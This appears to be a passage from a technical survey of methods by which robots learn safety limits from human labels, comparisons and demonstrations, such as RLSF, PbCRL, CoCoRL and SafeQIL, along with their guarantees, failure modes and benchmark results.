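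That works only for short segments. If an untrained robot starts by estimating a 0.5 probability that each step is safe, the product for 500 steps is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, so the robot is already almost certain that the segment is unsafe. An "unsafe" label then gives it nothing to correct, and it doesn't learn which steps were unsafe. When Chirra and colleagues tried to train a robot this way, the corrections started out large and then quickly vanished or grew out of control.

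To fix this, Chirra and colleagues replace the exact probability that a segment is unsafe, which is 1 minus the product above, with the product of the terms 1 − p(s, a). This is the probability that every step in the segment is unsafe. Most unsafe segments contain some safe steps, but the substitution splits one hard problem into many easy ones. Each step gets the label of its segment, and the robot learns to predict that label. Chirra and colleagues prove that this substitute error measure (a "surrogate loss") is never smaller than the original, so reducing it also limits how large the original can be.

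The best solution has a simple form. Let d_g be the number of times a step occurs in segments labelled safe, and d_b the number of times it occurs in segments labelled unsafe. (Neither has anything to do with the threshold d.) Then

p(s, a) = d_g / (d_g + d_b)

The robot gives the step a cost of 1 if this estimate is below one half, and 0 otherwise. In effect, a step gets a cost of 1 when most of the segments in which it has occurred were labelled unsafe.

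### Why correct labels can only make the robot too cautious

If people apply the labelling rule without error, an unsafe step never occurs in a segment labelled safe. For every unsafe step the robot has seen, d_g and the estimate are therefore 0, and the robot correctly treats the step as unsafe.

However, a safe step can occur in a segment that is unsafe for another reason. Carrying the cup over the edge of the table is harmless, but early in training the robot may often then move too close to the person's hand. If the step has occurred 30 times in safe segments and 50 times in unsafe ones, the estimate is 30/80, or 0.375, and the robot wrongly classes the step as unsafe (a false alarm).

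With correct labels, the estimated total cost is the true cost plus the expected number of safe steps that the robot wrongly counts as unsafe, with later steps discounted. If the threshold is 5 and a policy has an estimated cost of 5, of which 2 comes from false alarms, its true cost is 3. Chirra and colleagues conclude that any policy whose estimated cost is within the threshold also has a true cost within it. The proof requires people to have labelled every combination of state and action at least once. A real arm has infinitely many positions, so a neural network has to estimate the cost for most of them, and the guarantee does not cover those estimates.

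The overestimate is certain to disappear only if each segment is a single step. Longer segments take less labelling, but more harmless steps are then blamed along with the unsafe ones. If every segment contains an unsafe step, every label is "unsafe" and the robot cannot learn which steps were at fault. In the paper's driving simulator, an untrained car behaved so badly that long segments would all have been labelled unsafe, so Chirra and colleagues used labels for single steps there.

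False alarms can also perpetuate themselves. A robot that overestimates the cost of a region avoids it, so it never collects the labels that would correct the error. If it underestimates the cost, it enters the region and gets those labels. Chirra and colleagues suggest this as one reason why their simulated robots became overcautious when they kept only the labels from roughly the last two rounds of training. Similarly, the cautious user who keeps pressing the stop button never learns that the robot was safe.

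A designer could compensate for the overestimate by raising the threshold. This increased the reward in a task where a simulated car drives in circles between two boundaries. But the guarantee holds only if the increase in the threshold is no larger than the overestimate, and the designer can't know that limit without knowing the true cost.

### When people overlook the danger

The guarantee fails if people label segments with unsafe steps as safe. Suppose it is dangerous for the gripper to pass close behind someone's shoulder, and raters overlook the danger in 60 of the 100 segments in which it happens. Then d_g is 60, d_b is 40 and the estimate is 0.6. The robot gives the pass a cost of 0, so it is not penalised for making it. The estimated total cost can then be lower than the true total cost, so a policy may exceed the threshold even when its estimated cost is within it.

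If raters had overlooked the danger in only 40 of the 100 segments, the robot would have classified the pass correctly. A majority vote can therefore correct for a lot of random inattention if each kind of moment has enough labels, but not for a mistake that everyone shares, such as a false belief about the arm's brakes. The robot might still detect a danger that everyone overlooks if that danger tends to occur in the same segments as a more obvious one, since raters would label those segments "unsafe" because of the obvious danger.

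Long segments may make such oversights more common, because a brief contact is easy to miss in a long clip. Chirra and colleagues could not observe this, because every label in their experiments came from a program with access to the true cost.

With these perfect labels, in seven of 11 simulated benchmark tasks, RLSF came within about 80% of the performance of the best run of an algorithm that was given the true cost. In the Goal task, a simple robot called Point has to reach a series of targets without touching obstacles. With a cost threshold of 40, RLSF had an average true cost of 35.1 and a total reward of 24.7, compared with a reward of 26.2 for the other algorithm's best run.

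But the robot touches these obstacles so briefly that the researchers used a separate label for every step. The program labelled an average of 7,892 runs of 1,000 steps each, or almost 8 million steps. A person who labelled one step per second for eight hours a day would need about nine months. In other tasks, which limited the robot's speed or position, one label per run was enough, and the program labelled between about 650 and 4,200 runs. A small group of people could label that many in a few days if the clips were short.

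### Using one robot's cost to train another

Chirra and colleagues tested whether costs learned with one robot could be used to train another, which would spare a household from repeating days of labelling when it gets a new robot. Without collecting any new labels, they used the costs learned with Point to train Doggo, a four-legged robot that is much harder to control. For this to work, they had to leave Point's own speed and acceleration out of the cost and use only what its sensors detected around it, such as the distance to obstacles.

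In the Goal task, again with a threshold of 40, Doggo had an average true cost of 37.3 when trained with the transferred cost and 40.9 when trained with the true one. Its reward was lower with the transferred cost, at 1.20 against 1.45. In a task that required it to circle without leaving a marked area, it broke the limit 0.18% of the time with the transferred cost and 0.63% with the true one, again for less reward. The transferred cost made Doggo a little more cautious, as expected from a method that tends to overestimate cost. Each result is an average over only three training runs, and all the labels were simulated.

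The experiment suggests that a limit such as "keep away from the vase" can transfer between robots with very different bodies, but this may not hold for limits that depend on the body itself. For example, if a heavy arm needs 25 centimetres to stop and a light one needs 10, a cost that ignores speed and braking cannot be right for both.

### Why the right order can give the wrong average

RLSF treats each moment as either safe or unsafe, but many harms come in degrees. Comparisons seem better suited to these harms because a person can say which of two deliveries was worse. As the first section explained, comparisons don't show where the threshold lies, but labels can. Li and colleagues, in their work on PbCRL, point out another gap, which matters because safe reinforcement learning usually limits the average cost.

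Suppose a robot makes ten deliveries and the threshold is 20. Nine deliveries cost 10 each and the last costs 200. The average is 29, so the policy is unsafe. If the last delivery costs 30 instead, the average falls to 12 and the policy is safe. In both cases, a person who compares the deliveries will put them in the same order, and a person who labels them will call the first nine safe and the last unsafe. Even if every answer is correct, the robot cannot determine from these comparisons and labels whether the policy is safe.

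In theory, the Bradley-Terry model can infer the size of a difference in cost from how often people disagree about it. But with β = 1, it predicts that only about one answer in 500 million will favour a delivery of cost 30 over one of cost 10. If the worse delivery had a cost of 200, the predicted fraction would be even closer to zero, so no realistic number of answers could distinguish a cost of 30 from a cost of 200.

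This matters more because extreme costs are too common to ignore in many robot tasks, where one accident leads to others. A robot that has hit an obstacle is likely to be in a bad position for the next few seconds and may hit it again. The costs then have a heavy tail, meaning that a few very bad runs account for much of the average. Li and colleagues found such a tail in 5,000 trajectories from the Goal task. The costs that a standard Bradley-Terry model had learned for the same trajectories were distributed roughly symmetrically, and their average was below the threshold although the true average was above it.

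Their remedy changes how the robot learns from the label "unsafe". Let Ĉ be the learned total cost of a run, on a scale where the threshold is 0, and let σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The standard model and the new one both give the probability of the label "safe" as σ(−Ĉ). For the label "unsafe", the standard model uses σ(Ĉ), while the new one uses

σ(Ĉ − δ)

where δ is a positive number that sets the width of a "dead zone" just above the threshold. Under the standard model, the robot has to give an unsafe run a cost of 2.2 before the formula puts the probability of its label at 90%. With δ = 1 it has to go to 3.2. Training therefore keeps pushing unsafe runs further from the threshold, which stretches the upper end of the distribution and raises its average.

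Li and colleagues add a term that rewards the model for assigning clearly different costs to different runs, because a policy learns slowly when the costs are all alike. They also calibrate δ during training. The model predicts what proportion of the robot's recent runs are unsafe, people label a sample of those runs, and the algorithm adjusts δ to bring the two proportions closer. For example, if the model predicts that 6 runs in 100 are unsafe but people label 10 in 100 as unsafe, the model is underestimating the risk.

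The table gives the average true cost in three navigation tasks, with the total reward in brackets. In Push the robot also has to move a box to the target, and in Button it has to press the right button while avoiding moving obstacles.

| What the robot learned from | Goal (threshold 20) | Push (threshold 35) | Button (threshold 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true cost | 20.7 (23.5) | 36.2 (4.8) | 38.3 (9.0) |
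| PbCRL | 18.5 (23.4) | 34.9 (3.2) | 37.5 (8.7) |
| Standard Bradley-Terry model | 27.0 (24.3) | 41.9 (4.1) | 50.8 (9.0) |
| RLSF | 8.2 (5.8) | 20.1 (1.1) | 4.3 (−2.0) |

With the standard model, the policy exceeded the threshold in all three tasks, even though it appeared to meet the limit on its learned cost. PbCRL stayed just below the threshold in all three and lost little reward except in Push. The standard model did better in three other tasks, where a simulated body had to walk or run without going too fast. The threshold in those tasks was 5, and the policy met it in one task and exceeded it by less than 1 in the other two.

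More worryingly, classification accuracy, the usual test of a learned cost, would not have revealed the problem. In the Button task, the standard model correctly classified 82% of runs as safe or unsafe, and PbCRL 80%. A designer who chose between them on accuracy would have picked the standard model, which led to a true cost of 50.8.

However, Li and colleagues prove only that the dead zone gives unsafe runs higher learned costs than the standard model does, not that those costs are correct. The calibration step does not ensure that they are correct either. In the example of the ten deliveries, people reject one run in ten whether it costs 30 or 200, so the robot would arrive at the same δ in both cases. The correction works on these benchmarks because their tails happen to suit it. With δ fixed at 0.1 during the first stage of training, the true cost in the Goal task was 27.5, and with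 δ at 2 it was 16.5. Li and colleagues could tell that 1 was the best of the values they tried because they knew the true costs, which nobody would know in a home.

The experiments also had advantages that a home would lack. A program answered all 20,000 queries, and 18,000 of them were about runs by a robot that had trained with the true cost. The other 2,000 were about the learning robot's own runs. Without them, the true cost in the Goal task rose to 22.7, which is over the limit.

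### Two very different results for RLSF

RLSF earned a reward of 24.7 in the Goal task when its designers tested it and 5.8 when Li and colleagues did. The tests used different thresholds (40 and 20, respectively), and their labels covered different amounts of behaviour.

The threshold explains only a small part of the drop, and the labels matter far more. Robots that knew the true cost earned 26.2 at a threshold of 40 and 23.5 at a threshold of 20, though the first figure is the best of several runs and the second is an average. Chirra and colleagues gave RLSF a label for every step, almost 8 million in total. Li and colleagues limited every method to 20,000 queries, and they attribute RLSF's poor result to labels that covered whole runs. When a run of 1,000 steps with a few brief collisions gets a single unsafe label, nearly all the steps marked unsafe are harmless. The learned cost in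 their test was 89.5, about eleven times the true cost of 8.2. Because 89.5 is above the threshold of 20, the robot kept trying to reduce a cost that consisted mostly of false alarms, and it gave up most of the task in the process.

The two results therefore don't contradict each other. Chirra and colleagues had already reported that with longer segments in the Goal task, the overestimate grew considerably and performance dropped sharply. If the danger is brief, the second test is a better guide to using RLSF with people, since nobody will provide 8 million labels. If the danger lasts longer, as when a robot drives too fast, labels on whole runs may be enough.

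### When nobody can state the limit

RLSF also needs the designer to supply the threshold as a number. Users who can tell when a robot has gone too far can hardly be expected to state their limit as a number such as 25. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) assumes that neither the cost nor the threshold is known. A person only has to say, at certain checkpoints in a run, whether the robot has gone too far yet. If the answer is "no" after step 20 and "yes" after step 40, the robot crossed the limit between steps 21 and 40.

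The method assumes that a violation cannot be undone, so the answer never changes back to "no". This is true of spilt coffee but less clear for discomfort, because someone may forgive a robot that comes too close and then backs away.

A neural network with a memory processes the run one step at a time and produces a factor between 0 and 1 for each step. Multiplying the factors so far gives the estimated probability that the robot has not yet crossed the limit. The formula looks like the one in RLSF, but each factor depends on everything earlier in the run. A second of movement near someone's hand might have a factor of 0.99 the first time, but 0.4 when it comes after twenty others and exhausts the person's patience. RLSF would have to give both the same cost if the robot and the hand were in the same positions.

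The robot then needs a cost that it can add up, so Low and colleagues take the negative logarithm of each factor. A factor of 0.99 becomes a cost of 0.01, and a factor of 0.4 becomes a cost of 0.92. The designer chooses what share of runs must be acceptable, and the threshold is the negative logarithm of that share. Low and colleagues use 90%, which gives a threshold of −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. Unlike a limit of 25, the required share means the same thing whatever units the hidden cost is in.

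Using logarithms makes the limit stricter than 90%. Suppose nine runs each have a 0.99 probability of being acceptable and a tenth run has a probability of 0.1. The average probability is 0.901, which meets the 90% requirement, but the average cost is 0.24, more than twice the threshold. The limit errs on the side of caution as long as the network's probabilities are accurate.

This approach avoids the problem of the wrong average by setting a requirement on the share of runs that people accept. A robot can learn this share from labels, but not the average cost of its runs. However, the requirement ignores severity. In the example of the ten deliveries, people accept nine under each policy, so both policies meet a 90% requirement, even though one includes a delivery with a cost of 200. If that delivery ended with a scald, a user would want the robot to treat it as worse than a delivery that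 came slightly too close. Low and colleagues mention graded judgements as a direction for future work.

For their main experiments, Low and colleagues used a program that had access to the true cost and a hidden threshold of 25. In eight simulated tasks, they compared their method with RLSF, which was given the threshold, and with a simpler network that had to learn both the cost and the threshold. Their method kept the average true cost below 25 in all eight tasks, RLSF in seven, and the simpler network in three. They suspect that the simpler network did worse because many combinations of cost and threshold fit the same labels equally well.

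The comparison with RLSF is closer than the count suggests. In the two tasks where a simulated body (HalfCheetah or Walker2d) had to run without going too fast, RLSF earned more reward at a much lower true cost. The labels also did not suit RLSF. In this test, "safe" meant that the total cost so far was below 25, so a stretch with several unsafe steps could still be labelled "safe". RLSF's guarantee assumes that this does not happen, which could explain its one failure, an average cost of 33.8 in a driving task.

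The new method needed labels on about 2,700 to 5,800 runs per task, with a checkpoint every 20 steps, in addition to the data used to pretrain the network. A run of 1,000 steps has 50 checkpoints, but because a violation cannot be undone, a person would only need to mark the first checkpoint at which the robot had gone too far.

The learned costs tended to peak near the step at which the true total passed the limit of 25. This helps the robot avoid crossing the limit, but the peak does not identify the cause in the usual sense. If 26 equally bad moments take the total over the limit, the last one is assigned most of the learned cost. Low and colleagues therefore describe the learned cost as a signal for controlling the robot, not a reconstruction of the hidden cost.

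### Tests with wrong labels and real people

So far, every result has come from programs that judge each run by its true cost, but people's ratings are less consistent. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants rated runs of simulated robots. Unlike the simulated raters in the same work, they often gave different ratings to runs with similar total rewards. Some participants also put only one run in certain rating classes. The study concerned reward, but there is no obvious reason why people would rate safety more consistently.

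One way to approximate this is to corrupt some of the simulated answers. Li and colleagues state that PbCRL assumes feedback without noise or inconsistency, but they also report a test in which 5%, 10% or 30% of the preference labels were wrong. They compared the learned distribution of costs with the true one using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one distribution must be shifted to match the other. In the Goal task, PbCRL's distance rose from 16.8 with clean labels to 36.8 with 10% noise, while the standard model's rose from 42.7 to 60.1. At 30% noise the two distances were about equal, at 82.8 and 79.6. In a driving task, they were almost equal at every noise level up to 10%.

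PbCRL therefore keeps its advantage in the Goal task when a moderate share of the answers is wrong, but loses it when nearly a third are. These distances describe only the learned costs, not how safely a robot would behave after training on them. A program also generated the errors, so they poorly represent the mistakes of people who all misjudge the same brakes.

Low and colleagues report that their method also tolerates wrong labels. In a small test with human feedback, a person watched HalfCheetah and labelled whether it fell within 150 steps. With 100 labelled runs for each round of training from scratch, their method avoided violations more often than RLSF or the simpler network. This is a far more realistic amount of feedback than thousands of labelled runs. But a fall is easy to see and people would rarely disagree about it, so the test provides little evidence about learning from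 judgements such as "too close".

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2025) presents PreSa, a method that trains a policy directly from human feedback, without learning a reward or a cost. People judge which of two recorded segments is better at the task and whether each one is safe. Training makes the policy more likely to repeat the actions in segments labelled safe and less likely to repeat those in segments labelled unsafe, while also following the task preferences as far as possible. Gong and colleagues argue that errors in a learned reward and cost accumulate over a long task, and that training the policy directly avoids this.

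But the credit problem remains even when the robot doesn't learn a cost. An "unsafe" label counts against every action in the segment, so the robot needs other segments to learn which of those actions were harmless, much as in RLSF. In one group of ten tasks with simulated feedback, PreSa was safer on average than the alternatives that learned from the same kind of labels, but it still exceeded the limit in three of the tasks.

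Gong and colleagues tested PreSa with people on two simulated driving tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. Human evaluators provided the preferences and labels, then judged the trained cars without knowing which method had produced each run. They rated 85% of PreSa's runs as safe, compared with 63% for a version of Safe RLHF that first learned a reward and a cost, and 77% for a method that learned from overall preferences combining task and safety. PreSa's advantage over this last method fits the earlier evidence that asking about safety separately helps.

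Each percentage is based on 30 runs per task, so the gap between 85% and 77% could easily be chance, while the gap between 85% and 63% is less likely to be. People judged that the best of the three cars drove unsafely in about one run in seven. Because people also provided the labels, any danger they consistently failed to notice would have counted as safe in both the labels and the results.

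## Inferring limits from demonstrations

People can also teach a robot a limit without judging any of its runs, by doing the task themselves. Suppose someone carries cups from the counter to the table and always walks round a rug instead of straight across it. They never say that the rug is dangerous, but the longer route suggests that they have a reason to avoid it, perhaps because its edge is easy to trip over. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning uses this kind of reasoning. The robot knows the reward, sees that people passed up a better-paying route, and infers a limit that would explain their choice. (Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that there is no limit and infers the reward instead.)

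### What an avoided shortcut implies

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into a formula. They assume that people usually choose runs with a high reward but sometimes choose worse ones. If C is the set of limits, a person performs the trajectory ξ with probability

P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Σ exp(R(ξ′))

where R is the total reward and the sum runs over every trajectory ξ′ that C allows. A trajectory that breaks a limit has probability 0. The formula is exact only if actions have predictable results. The exponential rule comes from earlier work on inferring rewards, and it still appears in papers such as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026).

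Suppose crossing the rug is worth 5 and the detour is worth 3. If there is no limit, a person takes the detour with probability e³/(e³ + e⁵), or about 0.12, and takes it three times in a row with probability 0.0017. If the rug is off limits, the person must take the detour every time. The limit makes three detours in a row about 590 times more probable. A robot that initially assigned a 1% probability to the rug being off limits should raise it to 86% after seeing them.

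The evidence is much weaker if the shortcut isn't tempting. If crossing the rug were worth only 1, people would take the detour 88% of the time even without a limit, and three detours would be only 1.5 times more probable with the limit than without it. Demonstrations therefore mainly reveal the limits that get in people's way. In a simulated test by Scobee and Sastry, the robot had to cross a grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. Their algorithm failed to infer the ban on diagonal moves up and to the left, because demonstrators would rarely have made such moves even if they were allowed. Missing this limit does no harm until the robot gets a new task in which those moves are useful.

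One way to fill such gaps is to choose where the next demonstration should begin and end. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) does this with a statistical model of the unknown limit. In simulations and on hardware, its method located limits more accurately than one that sampled at random.

### Forbidding as little as possible

The formula favours limits that are too strict, because the demonstrations are most probable when everything nobody did is forbidden. After three demonstrations with a cup of coffee, the robot would treat almost the whole kitchen as off limits.

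To avoid this, Scobee and Sastry add one small limit at a time, such as a ban on a single location or a single type of action. At each step, the algorithm considers only limits that every demonstration respects and chooses the one that would rule out the largest share of the predicted runs. It stops when another limit would barely improve the match between the predicted and demonstrated runs.

The researchers tested the algorithm on recordings of 16 volunteers who walked round an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into cells one foot square and learned the reward from walks across the same floor without the obstacle. The algorithm marked only some of the cells that the obstacle covered, but enough to make walking through the rest unlikely. It also marked three cells where there was nothing to avoid. A looser stopping rule would have covered more of the obstacle but might have added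 more of these false limits. In the simulated grid, more demonstrations reduced the share of false limits.

The robot also has to know the reward. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that different combinations of rewards and limits can account for the same behaviour, which is why most methods assume that the reward is known and look for the smallest set of limits. In a home this assumption is doubtful. Someone may walk round the rug because they have just cleaned it or because they like to pass the window. In either case, the assumed reward overstates how much the shortcut across the rug is worth to them, and the robot mistakes a preference for a limit.

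### Detours with other causes

Someone who never noticed the shortcut would also take the detour three times, and the robot would infer a limit that doesn't exist. If one person in ten overlooks the shortcut, the probability of three detours without a limit is about 0.10 instead of 0.0017. Three detours are then only about 10 times more probable with a limit than without one, so the robot's estimate of the probability that a limit exists should rise from 1% to 9%, not to 86%.

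More runs by the same person hardly help. The ratio is still 10 after 100 detours, because someone who hasn't seen the shortcut will keep taking the detour. A second person who also avoids the rug raises the ratio to nearly 100, but only if the two would overlook the shortcut independently. If a sofa hides it from everyone, the second person adds nothing. The standard formula ignores the possibility that people overlook the shortcut, so a robot that uses it becomes more certain of the false limit with every run.

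The controls can have the same effect. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) considers competent people whose interface prevents them from demonstrating the most efficient route. If a joystick makes it hard to lift and turn a robot's arm at the same time, people will lift first and then turn, and the robot may infer that doing both at once is unsafe.

Some methods are especially sensitive to clumsy demonstrations. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) simulates random motions and keeps those that score better on the task than the demonstration did. It treats each as a violation, on the assumption that an optimal demonstrator would have used it if it were safe. But if a non-expert takes 12 seconds to guide the arm to the table when a safe route takes 10, the method will class the safe route as unsafe.

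Even a skilled demonstrator may convey a wider limit than they had in mind. Someone who wants the gripper never to touch a hand will also avoid states in which contact has become inevitable, for example when an arm moving at full speed is 15 centimetres from the hand but needs 25 centimetres to stop. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that the robot learns this larger set of states, from which failure is unavoidable, rather than the set of failures itself. The larger set is more useful for the arm in the demonstrations, because once the arm enters it, it is too late to prevent failure. But the size of the set depends on how quickly the arm can stop, so a lighter arm using the same limit would keep too far away, and a heavier one would come too close.

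### One careless run

If even one demonstration crosses the rug, the robot can no longer infer a hard limit against crossing it. Suppose 99 demonstrations go round the rug and one goes across. A hard limit gives the crossing a probability of 0, so the probability of all 100 runs is also 0. Without the limit, the probability is about 10⁻⁹², which is tiny but greater than 0. The robot therefore infers that it may cross the rug, and the careless run has produced a missed danger. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that every demonstration must respect a limit for their method to learn it. Somebody would therefore have to remove the careless runs first, but they would need to know the limit already to recognise those runs.

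A soft limit avoids this. If crossing the rug carries a penalty of about 6.6, its value falls from 5 to −1.6, and the formula predicts one crossing in 100 runs, which is what the robot saw. But as with any penalty, a large enough reward in a later task could outweigh it.

### Ranking the demonstrations

In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) use bad demonstrations as well as good ones to infer limits. A person sorts the demonstrations into a few groups, such as good, bad and very bad. A careless demonstration that crosses a rug, for example, goes into a lower group, where it helps to show that the robot should avoid the rug. Sorting takes less effort than comparing every pair, and three groups of 60 demonstrations each yield 10,800 comparisons between demonstrations from different groups.

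The groups alone don't show how much worse one is than another. Papadimitriou and Brown therefore add a margin m to the Bradley-Terry model. If run i is in a better group than run j, and R is now the average reward per step including penalties, then (with β = 1)

P(i preferred to j) = exp(R(i) − m) / (exp(R(i) − m) + exp(R(j)))

Without a margin, a difference of 2 between the runs gives a probability of 88%. With a margin of 3, it gives only 27%, and the difference has to reach 5 before the probability is 88% again. A large margin between "bad" and "very bad" therefore leads the robot to learn a much heavier penalty for whatever the very bad runs have in common. The dead zone in PbCRL, which pushes unsafe runs further above the threshold, works similarly.

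The algorithm starts with a random guess about which features carry a penalty and how large each penalty is. It then repeatedly changes one part of the guess. It keeps the change if the ranking becomes more probable, and keeps it half the time if the ranking becomes half as probable. The guesses it passes through show how uncertain the penalties are. The algorithm can test a guess without training a new policy, so it needed about a sixth of the computing time of an older method in two simulated tasks.

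In those tasks, a simulated body had to run forwards without passing a certain point, and the algorithm had to work out where that point was. Its typical error was about 0.3 for a limit at 8 and 0.4 for a limit at 10, compared with about 8 and 10 for the older method. However, the older method received 200 demonstrations that counted as good, some of which broke the limit, while the new one received 100 good and 100 bad. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the information about which demonstrations were bad.

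No people took part. Trained policies produced the demonstrations, and the researchers took the relative margins from the true rewards. In one task, the margins made the gap between bad and very bad about four times the gap between good and bad. A non-expert could probably say which gap was larger, but would be much less likely to be able to say by what factor. Ranking solves the problem of the unnoticed shortcut only if someone eventually takes the shortcut and ranks that run as highly as the detours.

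### Safe behaviour without knowing the goal

In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) drop the assumption that the robot knows what each person was trying to achieve. Their method, CoCoRL, relies on the fact that if several behaviours are each within a safety threshold on average, any mixture of them is too. Suppose one person's runs keep the gripper near a hand for 2 seconds on average and never tilt the cup too far, while another's never come near a hand but tilt the cup too far for 4 seconds on average. If both people are within the threshold, a robot that imitates each of them half the time is also within it, averaging 1 second near a hand and 2 seconds with the cup tilted too far. This is true however much a second of each behaviour counts toward the threshold, because the mixture's expected total is the average of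 the two people's expected totals.

CoCoRL treats every policy whose feature averages match some mixture of the demonstrations as safe, then looks for the one that does best on the new task. The robot needs to know which features the cost depends on, but not the demonstrators' rewards, the cost itself or the threshold. Lindner and colleagues prove that all policies in this set are safe if the demonstrations are, and that no larger set would be safe in every case. A policy with 2 seconds near a hand and 4 seconds of tilting might be safe, but the two people's demonstrations are also consistent with it being unsafe.

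Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is not enough to infer limits from demonstrations. Suppose the limit allows a robot to cross the rug in at most half of its runs, and a hurried demonstrator crosses in exactly half and goes around in the rest. A reward can make this mixture optimal only if it gives both routes equal value. But then crossing every time is also optimal, which breaks the limit.

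If a demonstrator overlooks a shortcut, CoCoRL only infers a smaller safe set than it could have. A careless demonstration is more serious, because the method treats whatever was demonstrated as acceptable. If a third person lets the gripper hover near a hand for 10 seconds, the robot will count averages of up to 10 seconds as safe. The guarantee also covers only expected total cost, so it cannot ensure that something never happens, and it assumes that everyone shares the same limit.

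Estimating the averages also takes many runs. With two features, one limit, 20 demonstrators and a γ of 0.9, the paper's formula requires 240 runs from each demonstrator. This would give 95% confidence that a policy exceeds the threshold by no more than 0.5, where the highest possible total is 10. Fewer runs may be enough in practice, but few users would demonstrate a task like making coffee even 50 times.

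Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL with demonstrations generated by a program. In simulated grids, it always produced safe policies, while three versions of inverse reinforcement learning, including one given the true rewards, did not. In a driving simulator, the car learned from left and right turns at an intersection and then had to drive straight. CoCoRL stayed safe and performed well after about 200 demonstrations. With fewer, it sometimes found no usable policy in the safe set and defaulted to standing still before the intersection. The cars trained with inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to other vehicles.

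### Staying near what people showed

*Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, a method that makes the robot pessimistic about situations that no demonstrator entered and does not try to identify the limit. SafeQIL builds on Q-learning, in which the robot estimates the total reward it can expect after taking a given action in a given state (the Q-value).

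They designed it in response to a weakness in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which extended Scobee and Sastry's approach. That method learns the probability that each action is safe and multiplies these probabilities over the run, much as RLSF does with its safety estimates. One unfamiliar step can therefore make an entire run count as unsafe, even if the robot returns to safety afterwards. Conversely, a large reward can lead the robot through a state that is as likely to be unsafe as safe.

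SafeQIL judges each step separately. A classifier estimates the probability φ that a state resembles those in the demonstrations. The value of a step is then roughly

φ × reward + (1 − φ) × log φ

A step with a reward of 1 is worth 0.89 if φ is 0.9, and −1.97 if φ is 0.1. SafeQIL also discourages an unfamiliar state from having a higher Q-value than the most similar demonstrated state. A robot that has strayed can still gain by going back, since it receives the full reward again in familiar states.

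For each of four simulated tasks, the researchers collected 40 demonstrations from people who steered the robot with a keyboard. The table gives the average true cost, with the total reward in brackets. VICRL, introduced in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infers a range of plausible limits. The imitation method rewards the robot only for resembling the demonstrations.

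| | Goal | Circle | Button | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reward alone | 49.2 (27.5) | 392.2 (58.8) | 299.3 (19.5) | 245.4 (1.5) |
| VICRL | 63.0 (21.9) | 5.5 (26.3) | 34.7 (−14.1) | 55.8 (−9.1) |
| Imitation | 44.8 (7.2) | 34.0 (11.9) | 98.2 (0.1) | 88.0 (0.8) |
| SafeQIL | 34.2 (5.3) | 29.3 (27.1) | 70.1 (−3.8) | 57.2 (−0.6) |
| Human demonstrator | 0 (11.4) | 0 (24.3) | 0 (14.1) | 0 (7.5) |

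SafeQIL reduced the cost in every task compared with training on reward alone. VICRL had a lower cost in three of the four tasks, but it failed badly at two of them, Button and Push. The demonstrators (last row) never incurred any cost, and in three tasks they also earned more reward than SafeQIL. Forty zero-cost demonstrations were therefore not enough to make any of these methods as safe as the people they learned from.

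The results also varied a lot between training runs, and each method had only three. In the Button task, SafeQIL's cost of 70.1 had a standard deviation of 73. When the researchers removed the cap on Q-values in the Goal task, the average cost fell slightly, from 34.2 to 29.0, but became less consistent. It is hard to tell from so few runs how much the cap contributes.

### Showing the robot what is almost dangerous

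The methods above that learn only from good runs can only estimate where danger begins. Unsafe examples would help, but people should not have to get hurt to provide them. Some researchers try to do without such examples, as in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026). Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*, ask people for examples of nearly dangerous situations. While the robot holds a cup still, a person can move their own arm towards it to show which distances already feel too close.

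In their method, SECURE, these near-dangerous states have to surround the truly dangerous ones, so that a robot that never enters a near-dangerous state can't reach a dangerous one. This protection fails if the surrounding layer has a gap. For example, a person might show positions to the left and right of the cup but forget those below it, where a spill would land.

SECURE uses the examples to train a neural network that represents a control barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Training corrects the network whenever it gives a negative value to a state the person showed as safe or a positive value to one they showed as near-dangerous.

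A positive value is not enough to make an action safe, because an arm can be in a safe position and moving too fast to stop. The robot therefore accepts an action only if

(h(s′) − h(s)) / Δt + α(h(s)) ≥ 0

where s′ is the state that the action leads to, Δt is the length of a time step, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Suppose h is the distance to the hand in centimetres minus 20, and α(h) is 2h. At 50 centimetres, h is 30 and the gripper may approach at up to 60 centimetres per second. At 25 centimetres, h is 5 and the maximum is 10 centimetres per second. At 20 centimetres it may not come any closer. To apply the rule, the robot needs a model that predicts where each action will lead.

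At each step, the shield draws a batch of actions from the policy and discards those that fail this test. If more than a tenth of the batch passes, the shield averages the safe actions, because the average is more likely to serve the task than a single safe action picked at random. It then tests the average too, because if half the safe actions pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average may lead straight into it. If the average fails, the shield uses the safe action in the batch that is closest to it. If too few actions pass, the shield draws a new batch with more variation, especially along the directions that seem unsafe, so that the robot is more likely to find a way round. In the two main simulations, finding a safe action took 0.06 to 0.08 seconds on average.

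### How well the shield worked

Yang and colleagues first checked the learned function in a simple simulation where they knew the correct function. With 800 safe and 800 unsafe examples, the learned function classed 4.1% of unsafe states as safe and 1.9% of safe states as unsafe.

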